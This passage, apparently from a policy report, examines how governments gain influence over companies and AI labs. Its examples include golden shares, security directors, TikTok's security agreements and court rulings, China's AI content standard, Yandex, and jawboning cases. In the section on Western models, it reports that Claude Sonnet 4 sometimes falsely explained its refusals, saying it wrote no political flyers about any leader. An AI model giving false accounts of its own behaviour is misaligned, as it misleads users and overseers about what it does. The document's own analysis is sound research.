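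France had no golden share in Renault, although R Street, which opposes government stakes in AI companies, calls the case the "starkest version of the golden share trap". The state had to buy enough stock to win a public vote, and everyone could see what it was doing. Nissan objected strongly, and that December the state agreed to cap its votes on most routine matters.

Government influence at the aircraft maker Airbus once extended beyond security to ordinary business decisions. After the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006, the French and German leaders negotiated over whose workers would lose their jobs. The company's chief executive called political interference a "poison". In a reform of 2012–13, the governments gave up much of their control over the whole group but kept narrower security rights. France can, for example, approve or reject outside directors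 of the subsidiary that holds sensitive French military assets, but it cannot propose candidates.

### Outside directors at defence contractors

Foreign-owned American defence contractors provide the longest record of government-approved directors. For example, the main American business of the British arms maker BAE Systems operates under a special security agreement.

The outside directors at such a company have no previous ties to it or its parent. The owner normally nominates them, and the Pentagon's security agency approves them. They owe the company the usual duties of care and loyalty, and must also keep the parent away from classified work and export-controlled technology. To do this, they approve visits by the parent's staff, check the company's communications with the parent, and report violations to the government. They meet the agency once a year to review how the arrangement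 is working. Directors who run a company under a proxy agreement have the same security duties.

The Pentagon clears roughly 10,000 companies for classified work, and probably a few hundred of them operate under some kind of foreign-ownership agreement. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was worried about too little oversight of these companies rather than too much. It found that the Pentagon's security agency did not know how many there were and did not collect enough information on the contractors' foreign dealings to supervise them properly.

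No well-known audit or study has found these directors using their seats to push a government's political aims. This evidence is useful but limited, because much of the work is secret and auditors mainly looked for leaks to foreign owners, so they could have missed political meddling. Officials also had little to gain from meddling. Unlike TikTok, which also has security directors, a company that makes radar parts has almost no influence on what the public believes.

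Foreign-investment agreements in other industries also often require a government-approved director. David Plotinsky, a former acting chief of the Justice Department's foreign investment section, told S&P Global that the US Steel terms were in many ways not that different from usual practice. He may be right about the individual clauses, but he knew of no earlier agreement that set a level of capital spending. It was commercial terms like this one that drew officials into the company's ordinary decisions.

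### Inspectors and bank examiners

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s. They can walk through the plant at any time, attend meetings and read its records, and the commission reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. They cannot run the plant, but they check whether it complies with its licence and the safety rules, and the commission publishes most of their findings. To impose a new requirement on an existing plant, the commission must usually show that the safety gain is substantial and worth the cost.

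The best-known failure of this system was that it was too lenient. In 2001 the commission let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay shutting down for an inspection, and workers later found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances had influenced the delay. Permanent on-site inspectors may trust a company too much, which is a safety problem but not a sign of political control.

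Bank examiners have similar access, and some work full-time inside the largest banks. Their supervision did reach into political disputes through a category called reputation risk, the chance that bad publicity, including publicity about a customer, will damage the bank. The danger is real because depositors who lose confidence can withdraw their money in hours. But almost any unpopular customer can bring bad publicity, so the category gave examiners a reason to ask about businesses that were lawful and paid their debts.

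In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, published a list of merchants it linked to high-risk payments. The list put gun and ammunition sellers alongside Ponzi schemes. Two years later the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent businesses. Critics said officials were using the list and the investigation to cut off lawful trades they disliked, and the corporation withdrew the list in 2014.

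Its inspector general found in 2015 that the corporation had played only a minor part in Choke Point, and found no evidence that it had used the list to target banks. A second inquiry, in 2016, found that officials had pressed several banks to stop offering loans against expected tax refunds, without issuing formal guidance on them. The broadest accusations therefore went further than the evidence, but officials did use safety supervision to push banks out of a lawful business.

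In 2025 the three main federal bank supervisors moved to drop reputation risk from their examinations. An executive order that August directed regulators to look for banks that had turned customers away over politics or religion. This could protect people with unpopular views, but it also gives officials a new reason to examine a bank's choice of customers, this time on behalf of those the bank refused.

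### Breadth, holder and reasons

The breadth of an overseer's powers seems to matter most. A nuclear inspector who dislikes a plant's plan to cut jobs has to connect it to a safety rule, while the holder of the US Steel share can object to a closure directly. Reputation risk was similarly broad, though it was not a formal veto. A lab's security director with a brief as broad as "national security" would have similar room to object to a chatbot's answers.

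It also matters who holds the power. An outside director at a defence contractor is a private citizen nominated by the owner, and can refuse an official's improper request without losing a government job. Shapiro would find it harder to refuse such a request at US Steel. Spreading the power across an agency is only a partial safeguard, since the bank supervisors were career staff in an independent body and still overstepped.

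Officials who must publish their reasons find it harder to act on a hidden motive. The nuclear commission's inspection reports let outsiders compare a complaint with the rule behind it. Bank examination findings, by contrast, are confidential, and a bank generally may not disclose them even to defend itself. At Granite City, officials never made a formal decision that could be published, because the company gave in to a phone call. A duty to give reasons would therefore have to cover threats and informal requests as well as vetoes.

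The Intel case suggests that even good terms would protect a lab only from misuse of the post itself, since officials can still withhold money or threaten an executive. The arrangements that stayed closest to their security purpose covered reactors and classified technology, where officials had little political reason to overstep. They would have far more reason to overstep at a company whose product answers voters' questions about the government.

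## How far did TikTok's security agreements reach into content?

TikTok is the closest American precedent for security oversight of an AI lab. Officials spent years trying to address national security risks at a company that chooses which videos to show about 170 million Americans. The app's recommendation engine fills each user's feed with short videos it predicts they will like. Human and automated moderators remove videos that break TikTok's rules, and staff can also promote a video or limit its spread.

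American officials feared that the Chinese government could make TikTok's parent, ByteDance, hand over Americans' data or secretly slant the feed. A company can protect data by controlling who has access to it, but ruling out a slanted feed requires examining how the company chooses videos. Any agreement that dealt with both fears would therefore involve content.

### Project Texas

In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Under a compromise term sheet described in Axios' *Scoop* (2020), the US government would approve the board of a separate American TikTok, including a security director who would probably be a former intelligence official. Oracle, an American software company, would review the source code and every update. The deal never took effect, and ByteDance spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating with the Biden administration.

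During those talks, TikTok began carrying out its own plan, Project Texas. In July 2022 it created a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, to handle the work most likely to worry the government, which according to Lawfare included content moderation as well as access to Americans' data. The subsidiary also approved every decision to promote or demote a video in the United States, according to TikTok's account in the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024).

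TikTok would nominate the subsidiary's directors, subject to approval by the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, and the board would report to that committee instead of ByteDance. TikTok told Maryland legislators that each director would have significant national security experience, but publishing experience does not seem to have been a requirement.

### The 2022 draft, clause by clause

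TikTok submitted its last draft of a mitigation agreement in August 2022. Foreign investment reviews are confidential, so the public learned the details from a copy that Forbes obtained in 2023 and from the later lawsuit. The table combines the D.C. Circuit's outline with terms from the Forbes copy, as reported by Gizmodo and in Tubefilter's *A leaked draft of TikTok's U.S. government agreement shows unprecedented federal oversight* (2023). The term on moderation checks comes from *TikTok Proposes Robust National Security Measures as Viable Alternative to Banning*, which gives TikTok's side of the case.

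| Term | Effect on data | Effect on recommendation or moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Three tiers of user data | ByteDance could not have most personal data, with some exceptions | None |
| Government approval of the subsidiary's directors and senior managers | These people would control access to Americans' data | The same people would oversee moderation and the promotion of videos |
| Government veto over hires to the data security team | Would keep out staff whom officials distrusted | Little |
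| Oracle's inspection of source code | Could find hidden routes for sending data abroad | Would cover the recommendation engine |
| Outside checks on moderation | None | Would cover human and automated decisions |
| Government power to block changes to the US terms of service | Could stop new kinds of data collection | Could affect rules on what users may post |
| Government power to suspend the app temporarily | Would apply if TikTok broke the rules on protected data | Would apply if TikTok ran unreviewed code, and would silence every user |

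Under these terms, the government would have approved the people who could order a particular video up or down, but none of the terms would have let an official give such an order. An official might still have influenced those people, since they would have owed their jobs partly to the government's approval.

The draft also called for a security committee that would work in secret from ByteDance. Its members would have had to put US national security, as the executive branch defined it, ahead of the company's profits. Ama Adams, a Ropes & Gray lawyer who specialises in foreign investment reviews, said that inspection rights and an outside monitor were somewhat typical of such agreements, but that she had never seen language go so far in setting up a structure with allegiance to the United States (Ropes & Gray, 2023). A White House that considered critical videos a security threat could have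 appealed to that allegiance.

TikTok offered the checks on moderation to address fears of propaganda. They would have been more or less intrusive depending on the standard the monitors used. Monitors who tested whether TikTok applied its published rules equally could find secret favouritism without taking a side. But if they looked for content that helped China, they would have to judge opinions, such as those about Taiwan, which the government named as a possible subject of influence operations.

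### Why officials rejected the draft

Officials turned the draft down mainly because it left ByteDance with too much control. Some American data would still have gone to China, ByteDance's executives would have kept a say in the US business, and its engineers, some of them in China, would still have written the recommendation engine. Officials doubted that Oracle could adequately review so much code. They believed that even if it could check every line, China might still exert influence through the app's commercial features.

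U.S. officials did not trust ByteDance to keep its promises and said they lacked the resources to check whether it did. According to the Dayton Daily News, a Treasury official told TikTok that any solution would require ByteDance to sell the app and the source code to leave China.

TikTok considered the government's power to suspend the app unparalleled in a foreign investment agreement, while officials found it too weak because it applied only to certain breaches and did not let them close the app on their own assessment of the risk. That limit was one of the draft's best protections for free speech. An official who disliked TikTok's videos about a war could not have suspended the app unless it had also mishandled data or run unreviewed code. A security agency overseeing an AI lab would probably want the wider discretion these officials lacked, so that it could respond to dangers nobody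 had foreseen.

### What the courts decided

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok. If it did not, American companies could no longer distribute, maintain or update the app. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. The government argued that the law was justified because China could use TikTok to collect Americans' data and covertly manipulate what they watched.

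The D.C. Circuit accepted both rationales on 6 December 2024. It assumed, without deciding, that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a compelling government interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that the manipulation rationale referred to content, since officials were worried about what China might promote or hide. But he concluded that the law targeted China's secret control and not any message. New owners could show exactly the same mix of videos, and Americans could still watch as much Chinese propaganda as they liked.

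The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied instead on ByteDance's record of censoring content outside China at Beijing's request. The court found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having done such things.

Ginsburg wrote in the opinion that the First Amendment would not let an American government have "comparable control" over a social media company, a remark that matters more for AI labs than it did for TikTok. On that reasoning, Washington could end a foreign power's control of the recommendation engine but could not take over that control itself. But the ruling did not depend on this remark, and Ginsburg did not explain how much influence, short of control, would be too much.

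Six weeks later, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without a dissent, but relied only on the concern about data collection. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied. They held that protecting data was unrelated to the content of anyone's speech, so the law needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

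The Court did not decide whether preventing manipulation was a legitimate reason for the law. It found that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone, so the government could win either way. It also stressed that the ruling was narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

Even so, the law barred TikTok, after a sale, from cooperating with ByteDance on how the recommendation algorithm operated. The users who sued argued that protecting data could not justify this rule. The Court disagreed, because ByteDance trained the algorithm on users' data and, according to the government, had refused to stop sending Americans' data to China for that purpose. Some AI companies train models on their users' conversations, so a data rule could also affect how they train those models.

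Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious reservations about calling the law content neutral. He approved of the Court's refusal to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, and he was glad that it had not endorsed the manipulation rationale. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. Journalists and publishers routinely choose which stories to tell without explaining how they decided. The same objection applies to AI models, whose developers make many unexplained choices about emphasis. Before officials could stop a lab from manipulating its model's answers, they would have to decide what an unmanipulated answer looks like.

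Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have gone further than the majority and held that the law clearly involved protected speech. The law professor Eric Goldman thought the Court had conceded too much to the government. He argued in *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice* that nothing restricts expression more dramatically than closing the place where people speak. The decision gives the government considerable power over a foreign-owned platform, but it doesn't authorize officials to act out of fear of what a platform might show.

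### The 2026 joint venture

Trump took office three days after the ruling and repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration arranged a sale, which closed on 22 January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new American company (SiliconANGLE, *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done deal*, 2026). Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15% (*TikTok finalizes deal to create new US entity and avoid ban*). Existing investors hold about 30% (Canadian Lawyer, *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations*).

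A seven-member board governs the company. Most of its members are American, and none is a government official. NTD's *TikTok US Deal Finalized* lists TikTok's chief executive Shou Chew, Oracle's Kenneth Glueck and Silver Lake's Egon Durban among the directors.

According to Chain Store Age, the new company retrains, tests and updates the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, while Oracle keeps the algorithm in its cloud and helps check the source code. The company also has authority over moderation and safety policy, according to the announcement published by Silver Lake, while TikTok's global business keeps advertising, marketing and e-commerce. The company's chief executive, Adam Presser, used to run operations and trust and safety at TikTok, a job that included approving its content rules.

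TikTok presented the retraining as protection. A company memo quoted by Fortune (2025) promised a feed "free from outside manipulation". The 2022 draft had kept some data terms separate from content, but when the deal closed, TikTok listed content moderation among the safeguards that would protect national security.

Under the 2022 draft, Oracle would have inspected a company it did not own, but it is now both inspector and part-owner. Its co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2025 whether the new algorithm would favour his movement's videos, he said he would make it all MAGA if he could, but promised fair treatment for everyone. Masnick, Bode and colleagues (2026), in *tiktok ban*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, argue that officials' concerns disappeared once Trump's friends had a controlling stake. That is a serious charge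 of favouritism in the choice of buyers, but it is not evidence that anyone changed the feed.

### Did the new owners suppress political videos?

Within days of the sale, users complained that TikTok was blocking or burying videos critical of Trump and his immigration crackdown. Federal agents had just shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis. Some people who tried to post about the killing found their videos would not upload or showed no views, and others could not send the word "Epstein" in private messages. The company blamed a power failure at an American data centre, which it said had caused a series of faults, including false view counts of zero.

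An outage could explain failed uploads on every subject, and users would have noticed the failures most on the subject they were all posting about. It less obviously explains trouble with one particular word. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a state review of whether TikTok had broken the law by censoring criticism of Trump. Newsom is a Democrat and one of Trump's best-known opponents, so his review also put political pressure on the company's moderation.

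Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, looked for suppression a few months later. They measured reach as views per thousand followers, recording hourly view counts from 3 to 28 April 2026 for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts. The accounts took opposing sides on Trump, on Israel and the Palestinians, or on immigration enforcement.

When the researchers compared whole accounts, they found no significant difference in reach between the sides on any of the three subjects. They found gaps that chance could not plausibly explain only when they treated every hourly reading as separate evidence, as some earlier research had in effect done. But successive readings of one video are nearly identical, so they are not separate evidence. After the researchers randomly reassigned accounts to sides, which removed any true effect, this method still produced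 a significant gap 95% of the time.

Viewers liked, shared and saved anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos at higher rates. Ibrahim and Girmay think this is more consistent with a more motivated audience than with suppression, though they accept that it doesn't rule out suppression.

The study makes severe, lasting suppression of anti-Trump accounts unlikely, but with only 17 pro-Trump and 14 anti-Trump accounts, it could have missed a smaller effect. Its results are compatible with a randomly chosen pro-Trump account having greater reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump one up to about three-quarters of the time, compared with half if the sides were equal. In a separate analysis that adjusted for follower numbers and the age of each video, pro-Trump videos received more than twice as many views as anti-Trump ones, but with so few accounts the difference could easily be due to chance.

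Immigration enforcement was central to January's complaints, but the study had usable data on it from only 11 accounts, too few for any conclusion. The study also began more than two months after the complaints and had no data from before the sale, so it could not have detected a brief episode in January or shown what the new owners changed. Earlier research by Ibrahim and others suggested that TikTok's feed had favoured Republican content during the 2024 elections, when ByteDance still controlled it, so even a proven slant in 2026 might have begun before the sale.

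None of this settles whether TikTok suppressed political videos after January. A video can get few views because TikTok demoted it or because viewers were not interested, and view counts cannot show which. TikTok's ranking logs could, but outsiders do not have them.

### Who should replace a foreign owner?

Under the 2024 law, the president decides whether a sale has ended foreign control. The test covers the app's remaining ties to ByteDance and to foreign adversaries, but not the buyers' ties to the president. Congress had good reason to want ByteDance to give up control of the algorithm, but someone else then had to run it, and the president who approved the new owners is also a subject of many of the videos it ranks. Ginsburg's principle would stop a president from openly taking over the feed, but it would be much harder to enforce against owners who adjusted the feed to please him without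 being ordered to.

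## How do China and Russia use shares and licences to control content?

American officials wanted ByteDance out of TikTok because they believed Beijing could control the company. The Chinese state's formal stake in ByteDance is only 1% of one subsidiary, but it comes with a board seat. China also makes AI companies test their models for forbidden political content before the public can use them. In Russia, a state-controlled bank held a golden share in the search company Yandex, but the government influenced what Yandex's readers saw mainly through a law on news websites.

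### Small stakes in Chinese media companies

China calls these stakes "special management shares". Xi Jinping encouraged their use in 2013, according to Sayari (2026), a corporate data company. Under his proposal, a government fund would take a small stake in a large media company or one of its subsidiaries. The company could then raise private and foreign money while the government kept some control. The NZ Herald reports that the state has commonly used such stakes since 2015 to influence private news and content companies.

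On 30 April 2021, the ByteDance unit Beijing ByteDance Technology sold a 1% stake to a company called WangTouZhongWen. According to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021), three state bodies own the buyer: a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the party-controlled national broadcaster, and the investment arm of Beijing's city government. The buyer paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price would value the whole unit at about $31 million, so the state clearly did not pay a market price for part of one of the world's most valuable private companies.

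The stake carried the right to appoint one of the unit's three directors. The buyer chose Wu Shugang, whom the South China Morning Post describes as a government official. Press reports in 2023 said that the unit's articles of association gave Wu, as well as his vote on the board, a say in strategy, investment and senior appointments, and power over content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms, including the choice of a chief censor.

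The state took its stake in a subsidiary that holds some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. It therefore did not need a share in TikTok or the parent company to influence what Chinese users saw. Euronews (2021) reported, citing an unnamed source, that the stake gave the state no share in TikTok or in the parent company, which is registered in the Cayman Islands.

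Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, had sold 1% of a key unit a year earlier. The buyer belongs to the same internet fund, which the regulator and the finance ministry set up in 2016, and can also appoint one of three directors, according to Yang and Goh (2021). Weibo discloses in its annual reports to American regulators that the buyer can also veto certain decisions about content. This is the clearest public evidence that such a stake can give its holder formal power over content, because it comes from the company itself.

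Oster and Osawa reported after the ByteDance deal that investors and lawyers expected similar moves at Tencent, Alibaba and Kuaishou. In January 2023 the regulator's fund took a 1% stake in an Alibaba subsidiary, which also gained a new director. Two people involved said the aim was to tighten control over content at Alibaba's video service Youku and its web browser, according to the NZ Herald.

It is hard to tell how much these shares add to the regulator's power, since it could already fine a company or shut it down. A director probably helps the regulator most before publication, when he can object to a plan that outsiders have not heard about. Companies may also benefit, for example through an easier relationship with the officials who grant their licences.

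### A licence with an exam

China regulates generative AI through rules that apply to every service offered to the public, whoever owns it. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe the measures as an extension of the country's existing censorship system, in which companies censor content and the regulator supervises them.

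Article 4 of the measures requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before launch. Almost any general chatbot could fit that description. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

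The technical standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, turns these broad prohibitions into tests. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives the numbers used in those tests.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 questions on 31 risks | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
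| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on 17 risks | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Model refuses no more than 5% |

With a sample of 300, a model fails if it answers 16 questions it should have refused or refuses 16 it should have answered. The bank of questions it should answer must include some about China's system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore has to produce a model that discusses some political subjects in an acceptable way, because it cannot pass with one that refuses everything about Chinese politics. This requires closer control over content than blocking the whole subject.

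The standard also covers training data. If a spot check finds that more than 5% of the material from a source is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must not use that source. Developers also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it every week.

The standard's first category of risk lists incitement to subvert the state and harm to the national image with terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. One test covers them all and produces a single pass rate, so a model can lose marks for promoting terrorism or for harming the national image. CSET's translators note that the Chinese word *anquan*, used throughout the text, can mean either "safety" or "security".

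The list therefore mixes safety rules, such as a ban on promoting terrorism, with viewpoint rules, such as a ban on harming the national image. An engineer preparing a model for the test has no reason to treat them differently.

The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, and CSET doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts on companies that compete fiercely and update their models quickly. But the authorities wrote it to support filing and testing, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. The regulator also checks services after launch. Pan and Xu note that during a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that companies had become more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

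### What Chinese models refuse to say

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five foreign ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. The sources for the questions included events censored on Chinese social media and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most of the models each question 100 times. In Chinese, the refusal rates were about 60% for BaiChuan, 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Baidu's Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM. None of the foreign models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

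When a model refuses to answer, users can at least tell that something is missing, but some of the Chinese models' other answers were false. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Chinese models might refuse more because they learn from censored text, or because their developers have fewer resources. Pan and Xu tested these explanations and found that switching from Chinese to English changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just generally weaker or more cautious. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 measures, refused least, but its academic origins could explain that too. Pan and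 Xu do not claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, so the exact rates are out of date.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. Ordinary caution is a difficult explanation to support, because a rally in China is no more dangerous than the same rally elsewhere. Requests that would help people organise increased refusals more than criticism did, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerated complaints but removed posts that could bring people together.

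*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would write social media posts on request. All the Chinese models except Z.ai's GLM 5.2 complied much less often when a claim was factually grounded but critical of China. Their compliance rates were 55 to 78 percentage points lower than for similar harmless claims.

The same model can answer quite differently depending on the language of the question. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing unit, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The result is useful, but an American security body has now built a test of political content. CAISI used it to detect foreign propaganda, and officials could use much the same method to score how far a domestic model agrees with the government's critics or supporters.

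Tests of a model alone can miss censorship in the finished product. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, examined five Chinese chatbots in March 2025 by intercepting the traffic between each service and a user's browser. They found filters outside the model that blocked questions, answers and search results. Sometimes the model's nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before another program withheld or replaced it. A foreign company that downloads the model's weights would not get these filters, but it would get any refusals that the developer had trained into the model.

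### Western models' reluctance to criticise repressive governments

American models show a milder form of the same pattern, though nobody has found a government order behind it. The evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and collected 13,524 responses. It asked the models in English, from an internet address in Australia, about five places that punish criticism of the authorities and five that generally do not.

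When the Board asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for permissive places and 59% for restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump every time but never wrote one against Xi Jinping. It sometimes falsely explained that it did not produce such material about any political leader.

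Training data can cause this without an order. A model is trained on a great deal of text about people jailed for insulting Thailand's king, and its developer separately trains it to avoid requests that look illegal or dangerous. Together, these could teach it to refuse a request for a flyer about the king, even from a user in Brisbane, who would be breaking no law. The models' explanations are consistent with this. When they advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive places. But models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, and the Board could not establish the cause or rule out deliberate restrictions by the companies.

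Local speech laws can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan protects political speech well yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Models may have learned to treat Taiwan as sensitive because so much writing about it concerns the dispute with China.

State media can also influence a model through its training text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The pattern held across 37 countries, according to UC San Diego. This is only a correlation, so the researchers also studied China in detail and found state-linked media in training data.

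In one example, ChatGPT's English answer was that China is not generally considered a democracy, while its Chinese answer was that this depended on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). A government that controls its press for domestic reasons may therefore affect foreign models without intending to. Some governments could try to produce this effect deliberately now that it is public.

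These findings make political control harder to prove. If an American model became less likely to criticise the US government, an outside audit might not show whether the cause was an official's request, the company's wish to please officials or a change in the training text.

### Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine. In 2009 it sold a golden share to Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, for one euro. The share let the bank veto the sale of a stake larger than 25%, but gave it no power over search results or news.

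The government influenced news through the law instead. In 2016 Russia adopted rules for news aggregators, sites that collect headlines from other outlets. From January 2017, an aggregator with more than a million daily visitors could be liable for spreading false reports unless it reproduced them word for word from an outlet registered with the state. Yandex responded by leaving unregistered outlets out of its news service. Its algorithm still ranked the stories, but the state could now influence which outlets supplied them.

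In July 2019, a member of parliament, Anton Gorelkin, proposed a 20% limit on foreign ownership of important internet companies. The bill could have forced Yandex to restructure, because it had a Dutch parent whose shares traded in New York. That November, Yandex offered a compromise, and Gorelkin withdrew the bill. Under the compromise, Sberbank's golden share went to a new Public Interest Foundation, whose board included representatives of universities, business and Yandex.

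The foundation could block anyone from acquiring 10% or more of Yandex and veto the transfer abroad of important technology or Russians' personal data. It named two of the parent's 12 directors, and in certain emergencies it could temporarily replace the head of the Russian business. Its duties, like those of a security director at an American defence contractor, concerned ownership and secrets, and its published powers did not include editing the news.

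After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the registered outlets on Yandex's front page largely followed the government's account of the war. Lev Gershenzon, a former head of Yandex's news service, publicly accused the company of hiding the war from millions of Russians. Yandex sold the news service that year to VK, a social media company with close links to the state. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the rest of its main Russian business to Russian investors for 475 billion roubles, about $5 billion. The price reflected the discount of at least 50% that Russia required from sellers from countries it considered unfriendly.

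The aggregator law could have produced the same Yandex news page without a golden share, so the case does not show that a golden share leads to censorship. But the limits on the foundation's powers did not protect readers either, because the state could still influence the news through that law.

### What could happen in a democracy

A small stake could carry great influence in a democracy too, if it came with rights over an important decision or belonged to someone who could punish the company in other ways. The Chinese internet regulator controls the fund that owns the shares, so a director from that fund can influence the company without winning a vote. Similarly, the US president holds a golden share in US Steel and also directs the agencies that regulate the company. Limiting the size of a government's stake in an AI lab would therefore do little by itself to limit the government's influence.

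Any government can stretch vague terms such as "social stability", as American bank supervisors did with "reputation risk". The Chinese standard is unusually exact about sample sizes and pass marks, which makes its political limits easier to enforce. A democracy that required a lab to pass security tests would also need to specify precisely what the questions cover. Even without a test, a liability rule could affect a model's answers if it made approved sources much safer for a lab to use than others.

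The rest of the Chinese and Russian systems would be much harder to copy in the United States. Chinese companies have no independent court where they could realistically beat the regulator on free-speech grounds, and Russian journalists who investigate political pressure risk prosecution. In the United States, a lab could challenge a written rule like China's pass marks in court, and reporters could investigate it, but a private request would be harder to challenge.

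## What has informal government pressure on platforms achieved?

American officials have often made private requests to publishers, insurers and internet companies, and many of the companies have complied. People who lost an outlet for their speech as a result have won in court when an official made a recognisable threat. They have had much more trouble when the company might have acted the same way without a threat.

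### Persuasion and coercion

The basic rule comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1963. A Rhode Island commission concerned with "youthful morals" sent a distributor lists of publications it found objectionable. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but it told the distributor that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions, that local police had the lists, and that cooperation would make a referral unnecessary. A police officer then visited to check whether the distributor had complied. The distributor stopped circulating the listed titles, and the Court held that the commission had violated the publishers' freedom of speech.

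The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed the rule in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. According to the NRA, a gun-rights group, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Two months later she wrote to insurers and banks urging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA, the same loosely defined category that federal bank examiners had used. Lloyd's cut ties with the group. All nine justices agreed that these allegations, if true, showed a First Amendment violation.

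Under these cases, officials may criticise speech as forcefully as they like and try to persuade a company to drop it, but they may not use the power of their office to punish or suppress it. They break this rule if someone could reasonably understand their conduct, in context, as a threat of government action aimed at the speech. Courts usually consider four factors, none of which is decisive alone: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to bad consequences.

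A promise of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. A reviewer who offered an AI lab quicker clearance in return for gentler answers about the president would be in as much legal trouble as one who threatened delay. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added in a separate opinion that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, because law enforcement routinely coerces people. A regulator with the legal authority to make a lab repair its filter against bioweapons instructions would not violate the First Amendment just by using that authority.

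The NRA won on the principle but could not collect damages, because a federal appeals court held in July 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless earlier cases clearly established that their conduct was illegal.

### Murthy v. Missouri

The largest jawboning case began in May 2022, when Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies. Three doctors, the owner of a news website and a healthcare activist joined them that August. The plaintiffs all said officials had pressured social media companies into suppressing posts about COVID or elections.

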